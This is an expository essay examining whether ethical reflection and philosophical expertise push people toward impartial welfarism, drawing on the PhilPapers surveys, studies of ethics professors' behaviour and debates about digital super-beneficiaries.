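# Whether moral reflection and philosophical expertise push people toward impartial welfarism

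## The prediction and the evidence it needs

Welfarism is the view that how good an outcome is depends only on how well lives go for those who live them. Impartial welfarism adds that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, and that outcomes with more total welfare are better. Utilitarians from Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick onward have built their ethics around this idea, but most people live quite differently. Parents spend more on their own children than on strangers' children, and nearly everyone puts people ahead of chickens. Philosophers have long argued about whether those same people would accept impartial welfarism if they thought about ethics for long enough and well enough. Psychologists can test parts of this by measuring whether and how people's moral judgments change when they study ethics, read arguments or have to think harder about a case.

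The answer matters more if digital minds are coming. A digital mind is a computer system that has, or that people suppose to have, experiences or other mental states that matter morally. If such minds could turn electricity and hardware into welfare far more efficiently than human bodies turn food and housing into it, an impartial welfarist would have a reason to shift resources from humans to them. Some people therefore predict that idealized humans would accept impartial welfarism and so favor digital minds over themselves. Idealized humans are actual people as they would be with full information, clear reasoning and ample time to reflect.

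Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, comes close to stating the first half of the prediction in *Future-proof ethics* (2022). He wanted an ethics that would still look good after a great deal of moral progress, whether society's or his own. His best candidate derives judgments from a few principles, allows enough small benefits to outweigh any harm, and counts anything capable of pleasure and suffering, including AI systems. He has reservations about it and compromises between it and common sense. Derek Shiller, a philosopher, supplies the second half in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines smaller and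 smaller human generations living in comfort. But he is arguing about what would be good, and he expects most readers to resist his conclusion. The full prediction combines Karnofsky's hopes about where reflection leads with Shiller's conclusion about who should get the resources.

Idealization here starts from real people. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes it as extending a person's present way of deciding in directions such as "What if I knew more?" In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suspect that many actual people would decline to follow the result, some because they would find their more reflective self alien. So the prediction could be true of idealized humans without accurately forecasting what actual people do.

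The idea of these digital minds goes back to the "utility monsters" that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. He meant them as an objection to utilitarianism, which would seem to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) treats such beings as something engineers might build. It calls them super-beneficiaries, meaning beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources, and lists nine paths to superhuman welfare. Software can be copied quickly and costs little to run. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Designers could leave out the boredom that dulls human pleasures, or give a mind preferences that are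 trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for the consultancy Arb Research, points out that not every path fits the definition, since great numbers of digital minds would produce a great deal of welfare without any one of them being efficient at it. Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian should hand them everything and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful, though they do not recommend this themselves.

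### Three claims that come apart

Impartial welfarism combines three claims: only welfare counts, each person's welfare counts equally, and everyone's welfare is added into one total. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote with colleagues, separates these claims and notes who rejects each.

Someone who thinks that a wilderness has value even if no creature ever benefits from it, or that inequality is bad even where it harms nobody, denies that only welfare matters. She may still count everyone's welfare equally and add it up. A devoted father may think that only welfare matters, but that his daughter's matters more than a stranger's. Adding up welfare is a further commitment. Someone can agree that only welfare matters and that everyone's counts equally, yet deny that sparing any number of people a mild headache could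 outweigh saving one life.

Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse-off whoever they are, depart from impartial welfarism in a way that matters for digital minds. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell imagines a monster that begins in unending agony. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this creature a year of torture. He finds it very plausible that giving it all the world's spare resources would be right. If he is correct, people can't be repelled by Nozick's monster because one being's interests outweigh everyone else's. He suggests that they may be repelled because the monster was already well off, or because they cannot really imagine that much happiness in one being and so judge a less extreme case. A blissful digital mind is like Nozick's monster, and a prioritarian would give less weight to further gains to it.

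Consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends only on outcomes, does not require welfarism, since a consequentialist may rank outcomes by their beauty or equality. Someone can also rank outcomes exactly as an impartial welfarist does and still refuse to steal to bring about the best one. Evidence that people are becoming more consequentialist therefore does not by itself show whether they are becoming welfarists.

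Two more terms divide the subject differently. Impartial beneficence is the readiness to help any being equally, even when this disadvantages oneself or one's own group. Instrumental harm is harming some to bring about a greater good for others. Utilitarians can be committed to both, but someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may still be unwilling to push a person in front of a trolley to save others.

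### One hundred units

Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide. A human gets 1 unit of welfare from each, and a digital mind gets 50. Returns are constant, so the hundredth unit does as much good as the first.

| Resources to humans | Resources to digital minds | Human welfare | Digital welfare | Total | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 100% |
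| 1 | 99 | 1 | 4,950 | 4,951 | 99% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 4,500 | 4,510 | 90% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,550 | 51% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 2% |

Each unit moved from humans to digital minds raises the total by 49, so an impartial welfarist would move them all. Yet reserving one unit for humans lowers the total by only 49 out of 5,000, or about 1%. Someone who chooses that division favors digital minds by 99 to 1 but still leaves humans something. Evidence that people would favor digital minds is therefore not evidence that they would leave humans nothing.

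Shulman and Bostrom propose a more lopsided split, with 99.99% of resources for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans. By a total utilitarian's standard, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything themselves, since a digital economy would be astronomically rich. The post for Arb Research objects that they never explain the 90% figure. Presumably they think extra resources do less and less for people who already live very well. The table assumes no such diminishing returns, and this affects the result. If the first unit kept humanity alive and yielded 60 units of welfare, the total with the reserve would be 5,010, and someone who only adds up welfare would keep the reserve too.

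If returns are constant, though, an impartial welfarist cannot ignore the 1%. Haggstrom (2014) makes this point in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, responding to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined converting the accessible universe into matter that only generates pleasure, except for the Milky Way, which humans and animals would keep. He called this nearly as good "in fractional terms" as converting everything, and was inclined to prefer it. Haggstrom answers that the other galaxies are the same under either choice, so they don't affect the comparison. The choice might then be between 10^24 thriving beings in the Milky Way and 10^45 even happier ones. He likens the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion other people are still alive. He also admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

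Haggstrom is right about what summing welfare requires. A person who keeps the reserve under constant returns must therefore care about something besides the sum, perhaps loyalty to humans or doubt about her own moral theory. She could even be a welfarist who takes the square root of each group's total welfare before adding, so that gains count for less the better off a group already is. Her best division of the 100 units would then give humans about 2.

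### Four steps

The prediction needs four things to happen, each building on the one before:

1. Reflection widens people's impartial concern.
2. It also leads them to sum welfare, which is more than caring about a wider range of beings.
3. They accept that digital minds have, or would have, great welfare.
4. They then accept human loss instead of sharing.

Wider concern often means less speciesism, which is giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone ("anthropocentric" speciesism favors humans). A person can reject speciesism entirely without summing welfare across beings. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2026) sets out two lines of thought that show the difference. On one, any entity that can deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, which would bring some future AI systems into the moral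 circle as individual rights-holders. On the other, the concern owed to a being is proportional to its capacity for pleasure and pain. If an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, the world's roughly 10^19 insects come to 10^13 human equivalents, over a thousand times the number of people alive. Each insect receives very little concern, and the total is large mainly because there are so many insects to sum over. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think equal rights could also have radical consequences if AI systems were numerous and their interests clashed with those of humans, but rights do not by themselves require anyone to maximize a total.

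Whether digital minds have great welfare is mostly a question about minds, and moral reflection may not settle it. An impartial welfarist who is certain that computers feel nothing will give all 100 units to humans. The post for Arb Research raises a subtler doubt, that all conscious minds may share the same maximum intensity of pleasure. If so, engineers could not build minds that feel more intense pleasure than humans can, though they could still build minds that need few resources and run fast. Modest doubt would not stop someone who maximizes expected welfare from favoring digital minds. In the example, she favors them as soon as she thinks it more than 2% likely that they get 50 units of welfare from each resource, because 2% of 50 is 1. This assumes that digital minds would otherwise have no welfare rather than suffer, and that idealized humans would bet on such odds.

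Accepting human loss is the harshest step, and people have several ways to avoid it. Before any super-beneficiaries exist, people can decline to create them, on the principle that morality is about making existing people happy, not creating more happy people. Shulman and Bostrom note that this reply no longer works once super-beneficiaries exist. Even then, many deontologists, who think some acts are wrong whatever their results, believe that giving away one's own property is generous but not required, and that taking other people's is forbidden. They could agree that the all-digital outcome is best and still refuse to bring it about.

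A person can also treat the loss of humanity as proof that a premise was wrong. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, both professional philosophers, agree that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves far lower priority than it gets. One of them is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would sooner replace or qualify the principles. This one case doesn't establish how often philosophers split this way, but it does show that accepting the logic need not settle whether to accept the conclusion.

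Even if each of the four steps is likely, it may be unlikely that all of them happen. If each had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all four happening would be about 24%.

### What good evidence would look like

The evidence first needs to show whether people who reflect move toward impartial welfarism, away from it, or apart from one another. An average can hide the last of these, since equal shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

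The size of the effect also matters. A shift from 3.0 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale may be real and still leave nearly everyone putting humans first. Idealized humans would have done far more thinking than any study participant, so extrapolating means guessing whether a small effect would keep growing with further reflection, level off or reverse. How long the effect lasts is evidence about this, because a change of view that disappears within a week probably reflected how vivid an argument was on the day.

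Causation is the hardest thing to establish. The prediction requires a treatment effect, which is a change caused by the reflection, teaching or argument itself. But a difference between experts and other people could also be a selection effect, which comes from who becomes an expert in the first place. Data on experts from a single point in time can't distinguish between the two.

Selection and persuasion can produce the same result in a survey of philosophers. Suppose 200 of 1,000 students lean toward impartial welfarism, and 6% of them become philosophers, compared with 2% of the others. That makes 12 philosophers who lean toward the view and 16 who don't, so 43% of philosophers favor it, compared with 20% of students, even though nobody has changed their mind. Now suppose instead that 3% of both groups become philosophers, 6 who lean toward the view and 24 who don't, and that years of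 study convert 7 of the 24. Then 13 of the 30 philosophers favor it, which is again 43%. Selection can also hide an effect of study. If most people who became philosophers started out hostile to impartial welfarism and some of them changed their minds through study, philosophers might favor it about as often as everyone else.

Following the same people over time lets researchers see who changed, but students who sign up for an ethics course may already be moving toward a new view. Randomly assigning people to receive either the argument or something else to read works better, because the two groups then start out alike on average. Even so, participants may change their answers because they are deferring to a teacher or guessing what the experimenter wants to hear. Those changes are treatment effects in the strict sense, but they don't result from reflection.

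Few studies combine long reflection with random assignment. Professional philosophers have reflected for decades, but there is no control group to compare them with. In randomized experiments, most participants think about the question for only a few minutes, or at most over a few class meetings.

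## What philosophers believe in the PhilPapers surveys of 2009 and 2020

Professional philosophers have spent more time on moral questions than almost anyone else, so their opinions may show the effects of reflection. The largest body of data comes from two surveys that David Bourget and David Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing. In 2009 they put 30 questions to philosophers at 99 leading departments, and 931 took part. The second survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, was much broader. In October and November 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them regular faculty in English-speaking countries and the rest philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

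Everyone received the same 40 main questions and a random 10 out of 60 others. They could then answer the remaining 50, and 925 people completed all 100. For each question, respondents could accept a listed answer, lean toward it, endorse several answers or write in their own. The table gives the share who accepted or leaned toward each answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. These shares exclude people who skipped a question or felt they didn't know the issue well enough. They can add up to more than 100% because some people endorsed several answers, or less because many chose none of the listed ones.

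| Question in 2020 | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|
| Normative ethics | Virtue ethics 37.0%, deontology 32.1%, consequentialism 30.6% |
| Trolley problem | Switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% |
| Footbridge | Push 22.0%, don't push 56.0% |
| Well-being | Objective list 53.2%, desire satisfaction 18.6%, hedonism 12.7% |
| Eating animals | Omnivorism 48.0%, vegetarianism 26.5%, veganism 18.4% |
| Environmental ethics | Non-anthropocentric 50.7%, anthropocentric 42.2% |
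| Mind uploading | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5% |

Virtue ethics, which puts good character rather than rules or results at the center of morality, had slightly more support than any other theory, but none came near a majority. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most philosophers favored diverting the trolley, and most opposed pushing the man.

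The response rate was 23%, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. The share of specialists in metaphysics and epistemology (the study of knowledge) was about 1.5 times as large among respondents as among those invited, while the share of women was smaller. When Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for specialty and gender, support for consequentialism fell by about one percentage point and support for virtue ethics rose by about two. They couldn't correct for unobserved traits, such as a fondness for surveys, that might be more common among supporters of one theory than another.

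### Consequentialism as a stand-in for impartial welfarism

None of the 100 questions was about whether only welfare matters, whether everyone's welfare counts equally, or whether to add up different people's welfare. Support for consequentialism is the nearest substitute, and it could overstate or understate support for impartial welfarism.

The share of respondents who endorsed consequentialism could overstate support for impartial welfarism, because a consequentialist need not be a welfarist or impartial. Of the 532 people who accepted or leaned toward consequentialism, 159 also endorsed deontology or virtue ethics. Some consequentialists also reject the verdict that people usually associate with the theory, which is to push the man off the footbridge. Since 30.6% endorsed consequentialism and only 22.0% would push him, at least 8% of respondents must have endorsed consequentialism without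 endorsing the push. Some of them may have a consequentialist reason not to push, such as thinking that pushing people off bridges has bad effects in the long run.

The figure could also understate it, because some deontologists may agree that more total welfare is better. They might choose as an impartial welfarist would if they had to decide which of two distant civilizations to rescue and nobody's rights were at stake. Many philosophers who aren't consequentialists do seem to care about numbers. In the survey, 63.4% of respondents favored switching the trolley, so at least 32% favored it without endorsing consequentialism. But saving five lives instead of one is an easy case for adding up benefits. The argument for giving nearly everything to digital minds may depend on harder cases, in which many tiny benefits outweigh a life.

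The survey therefore doesn't establish how many philosophers are impartial welfarists. The share could be far below 31% or, conceivably, above it.

### Welfare, animals and machines

The three theories of well-being in the table are accounts of what welfare is, and an impartial welfarist can hold any of them. Hedonists say that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Desire theorists say that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists, the largest of the three groups, say that things such as knowledge and friendship make a person's life better apart from how much the person enjoys or wants them.

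Which theory of welfare is right affects how easily engineers could build a super-beneficiary. If hedonism is true, they need only produce pleasure efficiently. If the desire theory is true, a mind with trivially easy desires, such as the one about fourteen stars, might be very well off. On most objective lists, neither mind would be especially well off. Most of the philosophers surveyed would thus have grounds to doubt these two designs, though not necessarily the whole idea, since a digital mind could have friends and knowledge too. The survey also asked about Nozick's "experience machine", a thought experiment in which a person can plug into a machine that supplies whatever experiences they like. About 77% would not enter it and 13% would, which is consistent with these doubts. This is weaker evidence about welfare than it looks, because someone might stay out for the sake of her children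 while thinking that her own life would go better inside.

About 45% of respondents held that it is wrong to eat meat in ordinary circumstances. This large minority has fairly wide moral concern, which is the first step in the prediction about idealized humans. But rejecting meat doesn't require giving animals' welfare the same weight as equal human welfare. Someone could count a chicken's suffering at a hundredth of a person's and still think a cheap meal doesn't justify it. She might also think animals have a right not to be killed, whatever the effect on total welfare. Answers to the environmental question are even harder to interpret, because a non-anthropocentric ethic values nonhuman nature for its own sake, and this can include rivers or ecosystems, which no welfarist would value in that way.

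Younger philosophers were more likely to accept veganism, with a correlation of 0.27 between veganism and year of birth. This was the strongest correlation with age that Bourget and Chalmers listed for any answer. Older philosophers have had more years to reflect, so if reflection were the main reason for giving up animal products, one might expect the opposite pattern. Perhaps reflection does move people toward veganism, but older philosophers started out much less sympathetic to it. A simpler explanation is that the generations grew up with different food and different arguments about it.

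The answers about machines are dated, since respondents gave them two years before the release of ChatGPT. Only 3% thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected the idea. For future systems, 39% accepted that some would be conscious, 27% rejected it, and about a third did neither. For comparison, 89% accepted consciousness in cats, 65% in fish and 35% in flies. The claim that some future AI system will be conscious is also much weaker than the claim that it will have superhuman welfare.

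Mind uploading means replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation of it. The 54% of the philosophers who answered who called this death were judging personal identity, and they could consistently think that the emulation would feel everything the original person felt. But their view matters for the final step of the prediction, in which humans accept their own loss, because people who could survive uploading might become super-beneficiaries themselves and avoid having to choose between humanity and digital minds.

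### Specialists in ethics

Only 358 of the 1,785 philosophers in the survey named normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, as one of their specialties. If careful thought about ethics leads toward impartial welfarism, these specialists should be closer to that view than philosophers of language or physics.

Bourget and Chalmers compared specialists with everyone else, counting only people who chose at least one of the listed answers, which makes the percentages somewhat higher than in the table above. Among normative ethicists, 48.7% endorsed deontology, compared with 37.2% of other philosophers. They list no statistically significant difference for consequentialism. In the trolley case, 87.8% of the ethicists would switch, compared with 82.1% of the others, but in the footbridge case 24.2% would push, compared with 29.4%. So the ethicists were more willing than other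 philosophers to redirect a threat, but less willing to use a person's body to stop one. That distinction doesn't matter in itself to someone who only adds up welfare, since either act kills one person and saves five.

The specialists leaned the other way on animals. Nearly 49% of normative ethicists rejected meat-eating, compared with 45% of all respondents. The gap was wider for applied ethicists, who study practical moral problems. Of those who chose a listed answer, 40.6% endorsed omnivorism, compared with 55.1% of philosophers in other fields. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) similarly found that ethicists held somewhat stricter views about vegetarianism but behaved no better.

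Taken at face value, this pattern suggests that expertise in ethics goes with wider concern but not with a greater willingness to harm some people to benefit others. That would support the first step of the prediction but not the last. However, the differences are mostly modest, and expertise may not be what causes them. In the philosophy of religion, 78% of specialists endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers, presumably largely because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people who already care about animals may go into applied ethics, and people who are sure that some acts are simply wrong may be drawn to moral theory. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that they can't tell from their data which way the influence runs.

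### The same people eleven years later

Some philosophers answered in both 2009 and 2020. Their answers are the closest thing in these surveys to evidence about which way reflection pushes people, because new people joining the profession can't explain why the same person's answers changed.

Bourget and Chalmers measure such changes with what they call the "swing". A view's relative strength is the percentage of people who endorse it and no other view, minus the average percentage across all the listed views on that question. The swing is the view's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009.

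Suppose that in 2009 view A has 40% support, view B has 30% and view C has 20%, while the remaining 10% give some other answer. The average for the three views is 30%, so their strengths relative to it are +10, 0 and −10. By 2020 their support is 36%, 30% and 18%, which lowers the average to 28% and makes their relative strengths +8, +2 and −10. The swing, or change in relative strength, is therefore −2 for A, +2 for B and 0 for C. B has a positive swing even though its support is unchanged, and C has no swing because its support fell by the same 2 points as the average. PhilPapers recommends swings over raw changes because a rise or fall that all the views share cancels out.

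Bourget and Chalmers report these figures for the repeat respondents:

| View | 2009 | 2020 | Change | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Trolley: switch | 74.8% | 67.4% | −7.4 | −5.9 |
| Trolley: don't switch | 6.2% | 10.7% | +4.5 | +5.9 |

These swings are large for the survey, since most were under 2 points. They also go against the prediction, because after eleven more years in philosophy the group had fewer committed consequentialists and fewer people who would divert the trolley.

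The net changes were small in absolute terms, though. Bourget and Chalmers don't state how many philosophers answered both surveys, but all the percentages in the table fit a group of 337. If that was the number, those endorsing only consequentialism fell from 99 to 80, while those endorsing only virtue ethics rose from 54 to 63. Whether chance could explain the net loss of 19 consequentialists depends on how many people moved in each direction. If 19 left and nobody joined, chance is not a plausible explanation. If 60 left and 41 joined, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear about 7% of the time if each person who moved was equally likely to leave or join.

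Some of the 19 may not have given up consequentialism. The 2020 form made it easier to endorse several theories together, and a philosopher who chose consequentialism in 2009 and both consequentialism and virtue ethics in 2020 would count as a loss for consequentialism. The share of respondents who gave an answer other than just one of the three theories rose by 5 points. The change in the form can't fully explain the losses, because virtue ethics gained supporters under the same rules.

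The trolley result is less reliable than it looks, because the footbridge question was new in 2020. Bourget and Chalmers found that, of the respondents who opposed pushing, 33% also opposed switching if they had seen the footbridge case first, but only about 16% did if they saw it second. Some people who had just refused to kill one person to save five apparently felt bound to refuse again. If half of the repeat respondents saw the footbridge case first in 2020 and reacted as the others did, this alone would raise "don't switch" by 4 to 5 points, about as much as it actually rose. The change may therefore have little to do with eleven years of thinking. Bourget and Chalmers also checked whether the footbridge case affected answers about normative theories and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests, so the decline of consequentialism needs another explanation.

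Reflection is one possible explanation among several. The repeat respondents had also grown older and advanced in their careers, and philosophical fashion may have shifted around them. They were also unrepresentative of philosophers, since 29.4% of them were exclusive consequentialists in 2009, compared with 23.6% of everyone who answered that year. Among philosophers at comparable departments, a group that includes newcomers, consequentialism's swing over the same period was only −0.5.

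So the repeat answers are weak evidence against the idea that further reflection turns philosophers into consequentialists, and even weaker evidence about impartial welfarism. A philosopher may become a virtue ethicist, seeing morality in terms of compassion and justice instead of outcomes, without caring any less about distant strangers. Bourget and Chalmers also can't track how philosophers' answers to the animal question changed, because they first asked it in 2020.

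### Who becomes a philosopher, and who stays

Even a perfect survey of today's philosophers would miss the people who reflected on ethics and then did something else. Some people suspect that this makes consequentialism look less convincing than it is, because a student who takes the theory seriously may decide that she can do more good in another career. The evidence for this is anecdotal. If half of all graduate students in philosophy were consequentialists, they would have to be less than half as likely as other students to become professors for the share among professors to end up at 31%. That would be a very large difference, but a smaller one could easily hide a modest tendency for the study of philosophy to make people more consequentialist.

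Departures from the profession could also distort the comparison between 2009 and 2020. Philosophers who became more convinced of consequentialism after 2009 and left the profession to act on it were probably less likely to answer again in 2020. Philosophers whose convictions had weakened would then be overrepresented among those who answered both surveys.

Selection also happens when people enter philosophy, where temperament might matter. Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), gave 314 philosophers, mostly professors, the questions from the 2009 survey and a set of psychological measures. They found little or no evidence that personality predicts philosophical views, but philosophers who were more interested in numbers, for instance those who find tables and graphs helpful in a news story, were more likely to be consequentialists. The correlation was 0.22, so interest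 in numbers accounts for about 5% of the variation in support for consequentialism. Self-rated skill with numbers was not reliably linked to that support.

If a liking for numbers comes before the philosophy, part of consequentialism's support reflects taste more than reflection, because liking numbers is not a reason to add up welfare. But believing that ethics involves sums could also lead people to pay more attention to sums. The weak results on personality call for some caution too, because Yaden and Anderson used only two questions for each trait and applied a strict statistical correction across 70 views, which makes false positives rare but small links easy to miss.

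They also gave the philosophers a cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose intuitive answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If being reflective led people to consequentialism, high scorers should be more likely to favor it. The correlation was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size.

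Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, looked for the same connection in a larger and more mixed group. He recruited 705 people through philosophy blogs, a mailing list and an online marketplace for paid tasks. About 280 of them had a doctorate in philosophy or were working toward one, and the rest answered versions of the questions without jargon. He added 14 newer questions, most of which involve no mathematics, because he worried that too many people already knew the bat-and-ball problem. People's positions on a scale from consequentialism to deontology had a correlation of 0.00 with the number of these questions they got right. His earlier study of 594 people, which used the older test, also found no reliable link.

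On the trolley problem, by contrast, people with higher reflection scores were more willing to divert the trolley, with a correlation of 0.19, as some studies of laypeople have also found. But this link disappeared once Byrd adjusted for philosophical training, personality, age, gender, skill with numbers and logic, and how much people said they valued open-minded thinking. Valuing open-mindedness was the strongest predictor of diverting the trolley, and having a doctorate in philosophy made little difference. The adjustment may go too far, since being open to changing one's mind is arguably part of being reflective, and adjusting for it removes some of what Byrd was trying to measure. Even without the adjustment, though, the more reflective people were no more likely to accept consequentialism as a theory, despite being more willing to divert the trolley.

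Neither study measured how long or how well anyone had thought about ethics. A reflection test takes a few minutes and measures the habit of checking a first answer. A philosopher who gets the bat-and-ball problem wrong may still have spent thirty years thinking about whether five deaths are worse than one.

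## Ethics professors' judgments and conduct

If reflection widens people's moral concern, ethics professors, who think about right and wrong for a living, should condemn some things that other professors accept, and perhaps live differently too. To look for both differences, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire in early 2009 to 980 professors at universities in five US states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy. The professors rated nine actions on a scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and then answered questions about their own conduct.

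The actions were stealing $1,000 from a host, paying dues to an academic society, voting, falling out of touch with one's mother, eating the meat of mammals, donating blood, not registering as an organ donor, ignoring students' emails and giving 10% of one's income to charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust relied solely on the professors' own reports about eating meat, keeping in touch with their mothers, donating blood, registering as organ donors and how much they gave to charity. They checked some other answers against state voting records and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They also sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students, and promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, to see which groups this would motivate.

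The checks give some reason to distrust the professors' self-reports. Among philosophers missing from the association's list, 44% of the ethicists and 39% of the others said they were members. Of 122 professors who said they answered every student email, only 31% answered all three test messages, though some later said they took "student" to mean someone whose name they recognized. Ethicists seemed about as honest as the other professors, so exaggeration probably distorts the reported rates of behavior more than the differences between groups.

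### Eating meat and giving to charity

On both issues, the groups differed more in what they thought than in what they said they did.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Professors outside philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals' meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Ate none at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Rated giving 10% of income as good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
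| Gave nothing in 2008 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Share of income given (geometric mean among donors) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to rate eating meat as bad, a gap of 41 percentage points. But they were only 8 points less likely than those professors to have eaten meat at their last evening meal, and slightly more likely than other philosophers. Of the ethicists who rated eating meat as bad, 27% had eaten it at that meal.

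Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists did not behave significantly better on any issue. That may be too strong for meat. Twice as many ethicists as professors outside philosophy said they ate no mammal meat, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. These reports also seem fairly reliable, since only 2 of the 110 people in all three groups who said they ate no mammal meat also reported eating it the evening before. The dinner figures fit the view that more ethicists avoid mammal meat and the rest eat it as often as the remaining professors outside philosophy. If so, 38% of all ethicists would have eaten it at that meal, almost exactly the figure in the table. The question about dinner is too imprecise to confirm this, because with groups of this size the true gap could be anywhere from 18 points in the ethicists' favor to 2 points against them.

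Still, people's judgments about eating meat were a poor guide to whether they ate it. Of 27 women in philosophy born in 1960 or later, 22 rated eating meat as bad, compared with 3 of 41 men outside philosophy born before 1960. Yet 38% of these younger women had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 37% of the other respondents whose age and gender were known. The group is too small to rule out a moderate difference in conduct, but a difference as large as the one in judgment would have been visible.

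Ethicists also set the highest standard for giving to charity. Only 9% thought the typical professor didn't need to give anything, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Among those who named a figure above zero, the average was 5.9% of income for ethicists and 4.8% for the other groups. But ethicists reported giving about as much as professors outside philosophy did. The correlation between how much they thought a professor should give and how much they reported giving was also the weakest of any group, at 0.33, compared with 0.62 for professors outside philosophy.

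Ethicists completed the survey at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer of a $10 donation. Other philosophers, who reported giving the least, were the only group that seemed to respond to the offer, with 67% completing the survey when it was made and 59% otherwise. That difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and $10 is a small sum, so this is weak evidence about anyone's generosity.

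### Where ethicists are stricter

Ethicists were also stricter about blood and organ donation. Among ethicists, 84% rated donating blood as good and 60% rated failing to register as an organ donor as bad, compared with 72% and 42% of professors outside philosophy. Like meat and charity, these issues involve help or harm to strangers or animals. The three groups gave nearly the same answers about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students. Ethicists therefore don't seem to be stricter about everything, but they are stricter where impartial concern would make a difference, which supports the first step of the prediction about idealized humans.

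Like the PhilPapers answers on eating animals, these judgments are weak evidence about whether ethicists add up welfare. The charity question did not specify who would benefit, so a donation to one's own church or old university would count. Among the philosophers who found consequentialism most appealing, 58% rated eating meat as bad, compared with 53% of those who preferred deontology or virtue ethics. Only 14% of the philosophers chose consequentialism, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that ethicists condemn eating meat because they add up welfare.

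### From judgment to conduct

On the measures that did not rely on self-report, ethicists did about as well as other professors. State records showed that each group voted about 1.1 times a year. Ethicists answered an average of 1.9 of the three emails, other philosophers 1.8 and professors outside philosophy 1.9. Schwitzgebel and Rust also scored each professor out of seven for conduct that most philosophers approved of. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and professors outside philosophy 4.5. The scores were equally spread out in each group, so ethicists were not divided between unusually good and unusually bad people.

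Reflection may have no effect on conduct, or good and bad effects that cancel out. It may also lead people to adjust their views to fit what they already do. The correlation between how highly professors thought of voting and how often they voted was 0.36 for ethicists and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust think the simplest explanation is that something other than philosophy determines how often professors vote, and that ethicists then adjust their opinions to match. The charity results don't fit this explanation, because ethicists' opinions about charity were less closely tied to their conduct than other professors' were.

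*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Schoenegger and Wagner, 2019) repeated the survey about a decade later with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other professors on nearly all the issues, including charity. Their judgments were less consistently strict than in the first survey, and on some issues they were more lenient than other professors. But ethicists judged eating meat more strictly and reported eating less of it. About 30% of them were strict vegetarians, close to the American figure of 27%. Together, the two surveys make it fairly likely that ethicists are vegetarian more often than other professors. However, Schoenegger and Wagner found a much larger difference between the American and European samples than between ethicists and their colleagues. Where and when professors live may therefore affect what they eat more than whether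 they study ethics.

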